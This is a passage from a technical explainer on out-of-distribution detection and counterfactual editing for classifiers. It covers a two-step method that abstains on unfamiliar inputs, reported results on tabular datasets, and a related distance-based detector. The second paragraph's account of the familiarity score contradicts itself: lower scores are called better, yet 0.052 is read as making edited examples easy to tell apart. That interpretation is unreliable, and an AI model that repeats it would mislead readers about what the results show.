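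Separating the two steps makes the problem detectable again. A familiar object in an unfamiliar style should need a large change to its class-irrelevant components and only a small change to its class-relevant ones. If the class-relevant components also need a large change, the input may not belong to any known class, and abstaining is safer than editing. This check depends on how well step 1 separates the two kinds of components. It can also fail when a new domain changes the features that identify a class, as when a sketch of a dog lacks the fur texture that a photograph would have.

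Keshtmand and colleagues tested the method on five small tables of data on subjects such as wine, diabetes and heart disease. They measured how often a real example scored as more familiar than an edited one. A score of 0.5 would mean the two were indistinguishable, but the researchers treat lower scores as better. On the diabetes data, their method scored 0.052, compared with 0.364 for the best of three earlier methods. A score of 0.052 means the edited examples almost always looked more typical than real ones, so the two were easy to tell apart. On two other datasets the method scored 0.860 and 0.918, so most edited examples still looked unfamiliar.

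The method searches through combinations of components, which limits it to data with few dimensions. *Counterfactual generation for Out-of-Distribution data* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2026) presents a later version, adds tests on images, and reports better explanations than existing methods.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) proposes detecting unfamiliar inputs by their distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. This test has to use the unedited vector, because after a mean shift the distance depends partly on the strength the user chose. Style shifting avoids this problem when it decides whether to edit, since its distance rule measures the original image. But the rule only checks whether the style is unfamiliar, so style shifting would also move an object of no known class towards the training data.
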